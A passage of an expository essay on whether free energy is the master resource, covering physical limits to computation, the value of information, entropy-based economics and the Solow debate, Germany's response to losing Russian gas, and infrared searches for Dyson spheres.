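A system can alternate between two states at this maximum rate, but it can move through a long series of different states only half as fast. Each joule added to a computer therefore adds at most 3 × 10³³ steps per second.

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If all its mass took part in the computation, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ J, and the two-state rate would give 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. None of this energy has to be used up. Lloyd describes a logic gate as borrowing energy from a battery and returning it after the operation.

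Memory depends on volume as well as energy. A system's maximum entropy limits how many bits it can store, and Lloyd estimated this limit by imagining a kilogram of matter turned entirely into radiation that fills a litre. The radiation would be at 590 million kelvins and could hold 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Doubling the energy in the same volume would increase the memory by only 68 per cent.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit. A system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

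2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere this is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, about 75 billion times Lloyd's estimate. Black holes reach the limit, but they are very small for their mass. If the kilogram collapsed into one, its energy and its maximum speed would stay the same, but its memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 5,000 one-terabyte drives. The computer therefore needs room as well as energy. Yet room causes delays, since light takes about 10¹⁰ times as long to cross the litre as one of its bits takes to flip.

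Lloyd's computer needs free energy to correct errors. If one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd takes this as a reason to run the computer well below top speed.

The top speed also depends on Lloyd's assumption that every operation produces a perfectly distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a design for a quantum computer that doesn't work this way. Its state is spread over many steps of its program at once, so moving forward by one step hardly changes the state, and the whole program takes it through only about three distinguishable states. The longer the program, the more operations per second each joule supports, without any upper limit. But the computer's clock needs a separate quantum bit for every step, so the design saves energy by using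 more matter and space.

Jordan concludes that a limit on computing speed also requires limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) presents both this objection and Lloyd's argument. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) adds that a useful computer may be unable to reach the theoretical speed, because it has to do more than pass through distinguishable states.

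### Atoms, places and pathways

Free energy is like money in that it can serve many different goals. A joule can help make paperclips or diamonds, whereas a kilogram of iron helps only with the paperclips. But making either product also requires the right atoms. A plant in full sunlight stops growing when it runs out of phosphorus, which its DNA contains and for which it has no substitute. The plant can't make phosphorus from other elements, because that would take nuclear reactions. Organisms may therefore need to compete for raw materials, which Boltzmann thought unnecessary.

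Free energy also has to be where an agent can use it. A solar panel in a cave gets no sunlight, and the whole Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

Some changes would release free energy but almost never happen. Nitrogen and hydrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure would lose about 33 kilojoules of free energy per mole of nitrogen by turning into ammonia, but a mixture of them can sit unchanged for years. The molecules first have to cross an energy barrier, and the reaction rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height, just as the rate of errors in a stored bit does. A chemical catalyst speeds up the reaction by providing a route with a lower barrier. Lowering the barrier by 20 kT makes the reaction about 500 million times faster. (The catalysts of resource theories can also affect which final states are possible.) An agent without a good catalyst can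 sometimes heat the mixture instead, but this takes more free energy.

### What a bit of knowledge is worth

Knowledge can save free energy or lead an agent to more of it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to measure how much a system's information about its surroundings helps it survive. They use low entropy as the sign that a system still exists. To value the information, they compare the system's entropy over time with what it would be if the correlations between the system and its surroundings were scrambled.

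Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information as information that a system needs in order to go on existing. A bird's memory of where it hid food is an example, because the bird may well starve if it is moved to a different forest. Rocks and hurricanes depend much less on such information. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year, and moving hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean makes little difference over an hour, even though hurricanes run on free energy from the ocean.

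In their computer model, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle place knows which one. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits of information. The agent can reach the three middle places without moving, so it only has to know whether the food is within reach, at the far left or at the far right, which takes 1.37 bits. After five time steps, the agent's entropy is 22.1 bits lower than if its information had been scrambled, a benefit of about 9.5 bits for each bit it knew.

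The return can be far larger. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules of free energy is in one of two places, and an agent has time to visit only one. If it guesses, it finds the hamburger half the time, so knowing the right place gains it 500,000 J on average. At 300 K this is 1.7 × 10²⁶ times the Landauer limit, which is generally the least work needed to acquire the bit. The agent may not have to do this work itself, since Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow that the environment or someone else might. But the energy comes from the hamburger, and the information would be useless without it.

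More information helps an agent only up to a point. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) simulates a forager that senses the direction of food, and finds that each bit affects its survival only below a certain threshold. The paper values information by its effect on survival, which isn't the same as achieving a goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that an agent almost always has to exist to achieve its goals. However, an agent whose only goal is never to start a fire would achieve it even if it stopped existing.

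### Paying once for a better method

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tried to relate a system's abilities directly to its power use. Perrier defines intelligence, I, as a weighted score on a set of tasks, and divides the system's power P by it. If a system can earn at most α points for each bit it erases, then over a time τ

P/I ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (ατ),

where F is the number of times the Landauer limit that its hardware uses per bit.

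Perrier assumes without proof that intelligence requires erasing information, on the grounds that planning merges many possible futures into one decision. But with Bennett's method for reversible computing, a computer can copy out the decision and then run the planning backwards, so the merging doesn't have to erase anything. Perrier accepts that it's unclear how widely the assumption holds.

A second paper, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026), deals with how much work knowledge can save. It compares a method for solving a whole class of tasks to a chemical catalyst, because the method opens an easier route and is still there afterwards. A table of stored answers doesn't count, since it can't help with new tasks. If the method contains μ bits of information about the class, and Γ is the factor by which it reduces the number of irreversible operations, then

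log₂ Γ ≤ μ + a constant.

Apart from the constant, each bit can at most halve the work, as a good question in a guessing game halves the possible answers. The proof assumes a search in which each missing bit doubles the work.

In Perrier's example, a class of puzzles has 100 yes-or-no unknowns, and every puzzle has the same 1,024 solutions, which follow a simple pattern. Without the pattern, a solver tests all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. At a billion times the Landauer limit per operation, this takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ J, about two days of humanity's energy use. Listing the solutions from the pattern takes only 3 × 10⁻⁹ J. Describing the pattern takes about 1,100 bits. If five sample solutions provide 500 of them, installing the other 600 takes at least 2 × 10⁻⁹ J, so the pattern can save more energy on the first puzzle than it takes to install. The saving is unusually large because the example compares against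 testing every combination, and practical solvers do far better than that.

Usually an agent has to use a method many times before learning it pays. If learning takes energy L, each task takes E₀ without the method, and resetting the method after each task takes r, the agent breaks even after

L / (E₀(1 − 1/Γ) − r) tasks.

Suppose learning a method takes 1,000 J, and the method cuts a task from 10 J to 1 J but adds a 1 J reset each time. The agent then saves 8 J per task and breaks even after 125 tasks. If it will do only 50, it uses less energy by not learning. Omohundro expects agents to improve their efficiency early, because they spend energy on an improvement once and benefit for the rest of their lives, but this holds only if they have enough tasks ahead.

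Knowledge can't remove every need for free energy. Extracting a kilogram of iron from its oxide takes at least 6.6 million joules, however skilled the engineer, because that is the difference in free energy between the starting materials and the product.

### Necessary but not always limiting

A resource can be necessary for a goal without limiting how well an agent achieves it. Suppose a bridge needs 1,000 tonnes of iron, and the builder has 500 tonnes and more fuel than the work requires. The builder needs fuel to build the bridge, but extra fuel doesn't help because there isn't enough iron. If the builder also has ore and a furnace, extra fuel does help, because 3.3 × 10¹² J could in principle produce the missing 500 tonnes. Free energy therefore limits how well an agent achieves a goal only if the agent has enough of everything else, or can use free energy to get what is missing.

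Arbital gives a related warning about instrumental convergence. Showing that a strategy is better than doing nothing isn't enough, because another strategy may be better still. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Similarly, more fuel may help the agent search for the hamburger faster, but being told where it is would help more. The article still considers it unlikely that an agent would do best by acquiring no resources at all. This claim covers resources in general, including matter and computing power, so it doesn't show that free energy is the one an agent will be short of.

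## Do economies treat energy as the master resource?

Every economy needs free energy, but prices don't follow the amount of energy used to make things. Rich countries usually spend between 5 and 10 per cent of their national output on energy. A sudden shortage can do more damage than that small share suggests, because households and firms need time to find substitutes. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 suggests that they can find more substitutes, and find them faster, than many business leaders expect.

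### The entropy law enters economics

In 1912 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed an "energetic imperative", that people should put energy to use rather than waste it. In the 1920s the British chemist Frederick Soddy argued that real wealth depends on a flow of energy, so wealth can't grow at compound interest forever as debts can.

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen developed such ideas into a theory of production in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, quotes his description of economic activity as "a continuous transformation of low entropy into high entropy". Since people can use a given amount of low entropy only once, he thought no invention could end the scarcity of fuel and ores.

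He also denied that capital, meaning machines and buildings, could fully replace natural resources. Workers and machines transform materials, which end up in the product or in the waste. A better saw wastes less wood as sawdust, but a carpenter still needs wood to make a table.

Georgescu-Roegen called low entropy necessary but not sufficient for economic value. He gave the example of poisonous mushrooms, which have low entropy but no value.

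### Pricing goods by the energy in them

Other writers did try to explain prices in terms of energy. The ecologist Howard Odum traced the energy behind each product back to sunlight. His student Robert Costanza argues in *Toward a sustainable and desirable future* that labour, land and capital all need one another, so none of them can be the basic input to production. Energy can be, he says, because it reaches the Earth from outside and nothing else can replace its ability to do work.

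A product's embodied energy is the fuel its maker burns plus the embodied energy of everything the maker buys. If a mill burns 20 megajoules (MJ) of fuel to make $10 worth of flour, the flour embodies 2 MJ per dollar. If a bakery buys that flour, burns another 30 MJ and sells the bread for $50, the bread embodies 50 MJ, or 1 MJ per dollar.

In 1980 Costanza published a calculation of this kind for 87 sectors of the American economy. When he also counted sunlight and the energy behind labour and government services, embodied energy accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the dollar value of output between sectors. Without those additions there was almost no correlation. Lavine and Butler (1982), in *Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors*, got 92 to 99 per cent with a measure based on sunlight.

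Critics replied that counting labour makes sectors look alike, because every sector pays wages. Suppose the mill pays $5 in wages and the bakery $30, and that it takes 2 MJ to produce what a worker buys with each dollar. With labour counted, the flour embodies 30 MJ, or 3 MJ per dollar, and the bread embodies 120 MJ, or 2.4 MJ per dollar. The flour now has only a quarter more energy per dollar than the bread, down from twice as much.

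Robert Herendeen, one of these critics, tested the objection with Costanza in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (1984). They left out sunlight and varied the wages in the 1967 data. With the actual wages, embodied energy accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among ordinary sectors. It accounted for 39 per cent when they left labour out, and 1 per cent when they reversed the wage pattern, giving low wage costs to sectors that had high ones. Counting labour therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

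The high correlation doesn't show that energy sets prices either. Large sectors buy and sell more, so their total energy and total sales tend to rise together. If value were proportional to energy, every dollar of output would embody the same amount of energy, but in the 1967 data, even with labour and government included, a dollar's worth of chemicals embodied 366 MJ and a dollar's worth of real estate 33 MJ.

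Costanza later described his result as a measure of energy cost rather than value. Cost and price tend to converge in a competitive market, but a factory can burn a lot of fuel making something nobody wants. Preferences can also lead to different prices for two things that take the same energy to make, such as a football shirt and an identical one signed by a famous player. Even Herman Daly, Georgescu-Roegen's best-known student, insisted in *Thermodynamic and Economic Concepts as Related to Resource-Use Policies* that the entropy law does not imply an energy theory of value.

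### How a finite stock could last forever

The economist Robert Solow took up the question of scarce resources after reading *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned of economic collapse. His model of 1974 relates output Q to capital K, labour L and the use of an exhaustible resource R:

Q = K^α R^β L^γ.

The exponents add up to 1 and show how strongly output responds to each input. Without the resource there is no output, but capital can make up for almost any reduction in it.

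Suppose the labour force stays constant, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. To keep output constant, R must change in proportion to K^(−α/β), or 1/K³. Doubling the capital therefore reduces the resource needed to an eighth. If the economy adds 2 per cent of its original capital every year, the amount it uses over all future time adds up to

R₀ × ∫ (1 + t/50)⁻³ dt = 25 R₀,

where R₀ is the first year's use. A stock that would last 25 years at the initial rate would last forever. In general the total is finite only if α is greater than β, which is the condition Solow found for constant consumption. Joseph Stiglitz obtained a similar result in the same year with steadily improving technology.

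This result depends on an extreme assumption. After 450 years the economy would have ten times its original capital, and each unit of the resource would support 1,000 times as much output. Georgescu-Roegen answered that thermodynamics limits how much output a unit of the resource can support. For some products, such as iron, it plainly does. But he cited the maximum efficiency of heat engines as if it limited technology in general, and Couix points out that it doesn't apply directly even to pumping oil out of the ground.

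### Cakes, cans and lumps of coal

Daly revived the criticism in 1997, three years after Georgescu-Roegen's death, in a special issue of the journal *Ecological Economics*. Costanza, the journal's editor, wrote in his editorial, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* (1997), that the challenge seemed a good opportunity to get a response from Solow and Stiglitz.

Daly compared Solow's model to a recipe that lets a cook make a cake a thousand times bigger with the same ingredients by stirring faster and using larger bowls. In *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, Stiglitz (1997) replied that economists measure output by the value of its services, not in physical units. A drinks can now holds the same drink with far less aluminium, and a calculator weighing a few ounces does the work of machines that weighed many pounds. He added that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years and that nobody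 takes their infinite horizon seriously.

Solow thought the entropy law was "of no immediate practical importance" on the scale of a human economy. Daly answered that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice.

Stiglitz's example of the can is a good answer to the cake example, but the can still contains some aluminium. His time limit also fits badly with Solow's 1974 paper on what level of consumption could last forever. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Daly's side showed that physical products need a minimum of matter and energy, but not that the value people get from them has an upper limit. Solow and Stiglitz assumed that output per unit of resource could rise without limit, but didn't show how. In 2009 Solow wrote that a switch to renewable energy was a more realistic way to think about the very long run than his earlier calculation.

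The same dispute had come up in 1991, when Jeffrey Young argued in *Is the Entropy Law Relevant to the Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity?* that the law adds nothing to how growth models treat scarcity. He held that entropy depends on what people find useful, and therefore on current technology. Daly replied under the same title, adding "Yes, of course it is!", that a concept can depend on human purposes without depending on current technology. Daly was right, because uranium held the same free energy before anyone knew how to build a reactor, and the invention only gave people access to it. But access is what matters to an economy, so Young had a point about which stocks economists should count.

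Young had also applied the entropy law to energy but not to matter. Townsend rejected that distinction as bad physics in a comment on Young's article. Mixing two materials raises entropy, as Boltzmann's example of the two gases showed, and separating them takes work.

### Can free energy buy back scattered matter?

Georgescu-Roegen went further than Townsend. Wear and rust scatter a little metal every time people use it, and he believed that no amount of energy could bring all of it back. He came to regard this as a fourth law of thermodynamics. If it were true, free energy could not make up for every shortage, even on a planet with unlimited sunlight.

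Physics contains no such law. Suppose copper is scattered through rock at one atom in a million. Separating all of it takes at least kT(ln 10⁶ + 1) of work per copper atom. At 300 K this is about 0.6 MJ per kilogram of copper, less than a tenth of the minimum for extracting iron from its oxide. Diluting the copper a thousand times further would raise this minimum by only about half. Real processes need far more work, because each kilogram of copper would be spread through about 330 tonnes of rock, and lifting that much rock by one metre takes 3.2 MJ.

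*The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* (Ayres, 1999) showed that complete recycling is possible in principle if a society has an outside source of exergy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive material. The stockpile allows recycling to be slow. For example, if a society loses a tonne of metal a year to a waste heap and can recover only 1 per cent of the heap each year, the heap grows until it holds 100 tonnes, when recovery equals loss.

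Sá Earp and Romeiro (2013), in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth*, argue that each round of recycling must lose some matter and energy, since otherwise production would be perpetual motion. But an economy that runs on sunlight isn't a perpetual motion machine, because it continually turns sunlight into waste heat. Their warning that waste damages ecosystems is more serious and doesn't depend on that argument.

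In *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* (2005), Ayres estimated that the economy's exergy use equals little more than 0.01 per cent of the solar exergy reaching the Earth's surface. He concluded that civilisation doesn't have to depend on a finite stock of fuel. But the optimists didn't persuade him either, because he saw no prospect of machines replacing plants, soil and the water cycle within 200 years.

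### Why a small share of costs can mislead

If energy costs 5 per cent of output, standard theory also gives it a small role in growth. A profit-maximizing firm buys energy until the last dollar spent on it adds one dollar to output. Using 1 per cent more energy should then raise output by about 0.05 per cent.

The physicist Reiner Kümmel and colleagues have estimated effects of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 per cent for the United States and West Germany, seven to ten times as large. Ayres holds a similar view. BPE Institute's *Thermodynamics of Economic Growth* reports that he treats energy as a third factor of production beside capital and labour, and cheap fossil fuel as a main cause of growth over the past 250 years. In *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, Furse (2025) reviews such research, which follows exergy until it becomes useful motion, heat or light.

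These estimates are hard to confirm. Energy use, capital and output have mostly risen together, so it is difficult to separate the effects of energy and capital statistically, and growth also causes people to use more energy. The amount of energy used per unit of output also changes over time. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that world energy demand had grown by 2.2 per cent in 2024, while the world economy grew by about 3.2 per cent, so each unit of output took about 1 per cent less energy than the year before.

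*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, analyses another reason a small share can mislead. An input's share of costs predicts the effect of a small change in its supply, but the effect of a large change also depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Solow's model. An elasticity of zero means that production needs its inputs in fixed proportions.

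Suppose energy makes up 5 per cent of costs and its supply suddenly falls by 20 per cent. The standard formula gives these losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.1% |
| 0.05 | 7.5% |
| 0 | 20% |

With an elasticity of 0.1, energy's share of costs would rise from 5 to 28 per cent. The share is small in normal times because energy is plentiful, and it is a poor guide to how badly an economy would manage without energy. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for changes in the share roughly tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

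### Germany without Russian gas

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put these ideas to the test in Germany. Gas had supplied 26.7 per cent of Germany's primary energy in 2021, and 55 per cent of that gas came from Russia. On 7 March nine economists, including Baqaee, published a study of what would happen if the supply from Russia stopped. They expected output to be 0.5 to 3 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Many industrialists expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted "to destroy our entire economy" (quoted in Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, *The Power of Substitution*, 2023).

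Russia cut off gas to Germany in the summer of 2022. According to Brookings' summary of *The Power of Substitution* (2023), German gas consumption fell by 20 per cent, yet output grew by 2 per cent in 2022 as a whole. Output shrank by 0.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and by 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2023.

The cut-off could have done harm even though the economy grew by 2 per cent. Russian gas was still arriving in the first half of the year, and the economy was recovering from the pandemic. A mild winter also reduced the need for heating. Inflation, much of it from energy prices, helped cause the largest fall in German real wages since records began in 1950. But the economy didn't collapse, and the forecast of a moderate loss was much closer to the outcome than the forecast of ruin.

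Moll and colleagues found that Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries, while industry and households used less. They also explain why managers tend to overestimate the damage. A plant that makes ammonia from natural gas can't run without it, but the country can import ammonia and use the gas elsewhere. Substitution is therefore easier for a whole economy than for most of the firms in it. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) emphasises the role of prices, which gave millions of people an incentive to save gas.

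### The price of a joule

The price of a joule of free energy varies, which it would not do if negentropy from any source could serve any use at no extra cost. An AA battery that costs 50 cents and stores 10,000 joules supplies energy at $180 per kilowatt-hour, about 1,000 times a typical household price for electricity. People pay the difference so that they can use devices such as torches away from a socket.

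The value of energy depends on when it is available as well as where. Germany's wholesale electricity price was negative for 457 hours in 2024, mostly when sunshine or wind produced more than the grid could use. In those hours, producers paid others to take electricity that would have been valuable on a still winter evening.

Step 3 of the argument, that negentropy from any source can serve any use, is thus a claim about what conversion makes possible, and conversion itself takes resources. Germany could replace Russian gas with gas from elsewhere because it had pipelines and could build terminals for tankers. It also replaced some gas with things that aren't energy, such as warmer clothes and imported chemicals. Money can buy any of these, but energy in the wrong place can't be used to obtain them until someone supplies the equipment to move or convert it.

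## Would a heavy user of free energy be visible from afar?

A civilisation that captured a large share of a star's light would have to give it off as infrared radiation, which telescopes could detect from far away. Astronomers have looked for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies and around five million stars without confirming a case. Most of these searches could detect only very large and fairly warm users, so they could have missed a civilisation that stopped growing early or kept its machines very cold.

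### Kardashev's scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by the power they use, as part of a study of whether humans could detect them. Centauri Dreams quotes his definitions, which in watts are:

- Type I: about 4 × 10¹² W, close to what humanity used at the time;
- Type II: about 4 × 10²⁶ W, the output of a star like the Sun;
- Type III: about 4 × 10³⁷ W, the output of a galaxy.

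The astronomer Carl Sagan later replaced the three types with a continuous scale,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10,

where P is the power in watts. Each extra 0.1 means ten times as much power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts humanity's energy use in 2024 at about 2 × 10¹³ W, which gives K = 0.73. That is below 1 only because Sagan's formula starts Type I at 10¹⁶ W, 2,500 times Kardashev's figure.

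The scale rests on the assumption that civilisations advance by capturing ever more energy. Assuming that energy use would grow by 1 per cent a year, Kardashev calculated that humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800. Humanity couldn't reach Type III that fast, because light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. Growth would have to slow once a civilisation was using all the stars near it.

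*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) finds that a straight line fits humanity's past energy use as well as an exponential curve does. If energy use kept rising by the same amount each year, humanity would need about 100,000 times the present age of the universe to reach Type II.

### Why captured starlight becomes infrared

In 1960 Freeman Dyson proposed looking for civilisations that surround their stars with energy collectors. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that Dyson had in mind a swarm of separate objects in orbit, not the solid shell people often picture as a "Dyson sphere", because a solid shell would be unstable.

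A swarm can't keep storing starlight for long. Chemical stores hold about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J) per atom, so a battery with the mass of the Earth would fill up in less than a day if it took in all the Sun's light. After that, energy must leave as fast as it arrives. Machines, living things and computers turn the energy they use into heat, and in space they can get rid of that heat only by radiating it.

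The temperature of the radiating surface follows from its size. A surface at temperature T radiates power in proportion to its area and to T⁴. If a shell of radius R gives off as much power as the star inside it, then

T = T* × √(R*/R),

where T* and R* are the star's temperature and radius. The Earth's distance from the Sun is 215 times the Sun's radius, so a shell there would glow at 5,772/√215, or about 394 K. A shell ten times wider would glow at about 125 K. The Sun shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometres, but these shells would shine most strongly at about 7 and 23 micrometres, in the infrared.

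A sparse swarm is somewhat cooler than a complete shell of the same radius, because its panels can radiate from both sides, while the shell can lose heat only from its outer surface. A lone panel at the Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at about 331 K.

### The best temperature depends on the purpose

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated the upper limits on what a Dyson sphere could do for different purposes. An ideal sphere can turn a fraction 1 − T/T* of the starlight into work, where T is the temperature at which the sphere radiates waste heat and T* is the temperature of the star. A shell at the Earth's distance could convert 93 per cent. A shell ten times wider could convert 98 per cent, but would need 100 times the area and so about 100 times the material.

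Computation gains more from a cold shell, because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. If L is the star's power output, the greatest possible number of erasures per second is

(4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*).

The factor 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat passed to a bath at the same temperature. Around the Sun, the formula gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second for the 394 K shell and 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ for the 125 K shell. So even a computing civilisation would get only about 3.3 times as many erasures from 100 times the material.

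If material is scarce, it does the most work close to the star. A panel ten times nearer receives 100 times as much light, which more than makes up for its lower efficiency. By Wright's formula, the best distance for a small panel doing ordinary work is about 1.6 times the star's radius. At that distance from the Sun, the panel would reach about 4,600 K and melt, so in practice it would go as close as its materials allowed.

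Shells built for other purposes would have other temperatures. A shell that had to keep its outer surface at 300 K for living things would be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A shell that sent its energy away as a radio beam would shed much less heat. At the Earth's distance, an ideal one would run at about 161 K and emit less than 3 per cent of the Sun's power as heat.

Wright also examined the "Matrioshka brain", a proposed computer made of nested shells in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. At the Landauer limit, the inner shells add nothing, because the total number of erasures depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. But nesting helps with activities that need the same amount of work at any temperature. Five shells between 1,000 K and 10 K could do work at 3.6 times the rate at which the star supplies energy,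 because each shell turns heat from the previous one back into work.

Wright concludes that most Dyson spheres would be fairly warm, since extra material brings so little benefit. Garrett replies that a civilisation with plenty of material and a limited supply of energy would prefer to compute at low temperatures. Wright is maximising computing per kilogram, while Garrett is maximising computing per joule. Nobody knows whether a real civilisation would run short of material or energy first.

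### Searches for warm galaxies

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) looked for Type III civilisations in data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in four infrared bands. The researchers began with 202,851 sources that looked larger than a point at 12 micrometres. After removing faulty data and known kinds of contamination, they inspected 75,846 by eye and listed the 563 reddest.

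The search covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85 per cent of the starlight into heat at 100 to 600 K. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could be above 50 per cent, but dust can also explain that brightness. It absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared, and galaxies that form stars quickly contain a lot of it.

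To do better, astronomers have to work out how much infrared the dust should produce. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) did this for 129 nearby galaxies. It used measurements in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, to model each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole together. Dust reddens the light that passes through it, so a galaxy with extra infrared but little reddening would be suspicious.

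None of the 129 galaxies needed a Dyson swarm to explain its light. The team also added artificial signals to the data to see which the method would find. In galaxies that form few stars, it could detect swarms that capture as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. From these tests, the team concluded with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

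*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers about 20,000 galaxies and gives waste-heat limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of starlight. It compares a typical infrared limit for the whole sample with the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way, so, as Curtis and colleagues point out, these limits aren't measurements of individual galaxies. The method also leaves out galaxies whose infrared colours suggest rapid star formation or an active black hole, which could exclude a real Type III civilisation.

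### Seven stars with too much infrared

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for Dyson spheres around single stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined WISE data on about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years) with data from two surveys at shorter wavelengths. They looked for stars that were brighter than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres and had no obvious natural explanation. They found seven, which they labelled A to G.

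All seven are M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that the data would fit Dyson spheres with temperatures of 100 to 275 K that capture 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but these stars showed no convincing signs of youth. Korn and colleagues also studied three weaker candidates, H, I and J.

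The infrared could also have come from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. WISE blurs objects together if they are closer than about 6 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres. In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources near A, B and G, although M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves that telescopes can detect. In 2025 they took sharper radio images of the source near G and found that it was a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

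*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then checked whether the infrared from the other nine candidates was centred on the stars. It found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only D and I showed no obvious sign of contamination.

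The James Webb Space Telescope observed stars D and E in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, bright enough to explain the extra infrared. A Dyson sphere that fitted the data would be less than 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for Webb to show as a separate object. Given the result for D, the lack of obvious contamination is weak support for I.

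Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about 12 in every million stars would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres and got two or three chance alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy lay behind them. The same rate applied to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since other checks would have removed many of them, but they think faint, dusty galaxies could account for all seven candidates.

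### What the searches could have missed

The galaxy searches provide strong evidence against civilisations that turn most of a galaxy's starlight into warm infrared. They can't show whether civilisations tend to keep growing, because the sky would look the same if there were no other civilisations. Griffith and colleagues cite Michael Hart's argument that a spacefaring species would settle its whole galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If Hart was right, the searches suggest that such species are very rare or that they leave most starlight alone.

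Smaller users are much harder to find. The extra infrared from D or E would have meant a power of up to about 10²⁴ W, or K = 1.8. A civilisation there with K = 1.5 would use a thousandth of that, far too little for WISE to detect. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) describes a way to draw energy from a star's rotation that would use only about 10¹⁸ W, so its waste heat would be far too faint for WISE to detect at the distances of most stars in its sample.

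Most searches cover only 100 to 600 K, so they can miss colder users. In 2016, the astronomer Brian Lacki searched for galaxies completely enclosed by structures slightly warmer than the cosmic background. Curtis and colleagues report that his search covered about three million galaxies and found none, but it would have missed a galaxy that was only partly enclosed.

Garrett argues that cold users needn't be faint, since they radiate the same total power as warm ones, but at longer wavelengths and from a larger area. Radiating one watt at 12 K takes about 425 square metres of thin panel, compared with about 10 square centimetres at 300 K. Existing submillimetre telescopes, which observe wavelengths just under a millimetre, could detect a 12 K swarm 33 light years away if it used 7 × 10¹⁹ W. The swarm would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ kg of material, a sixth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres.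 Surveys of dust around hundreds of nearby stars already contain suitable measurements, but nobody has analysed them systematically for this purpose.

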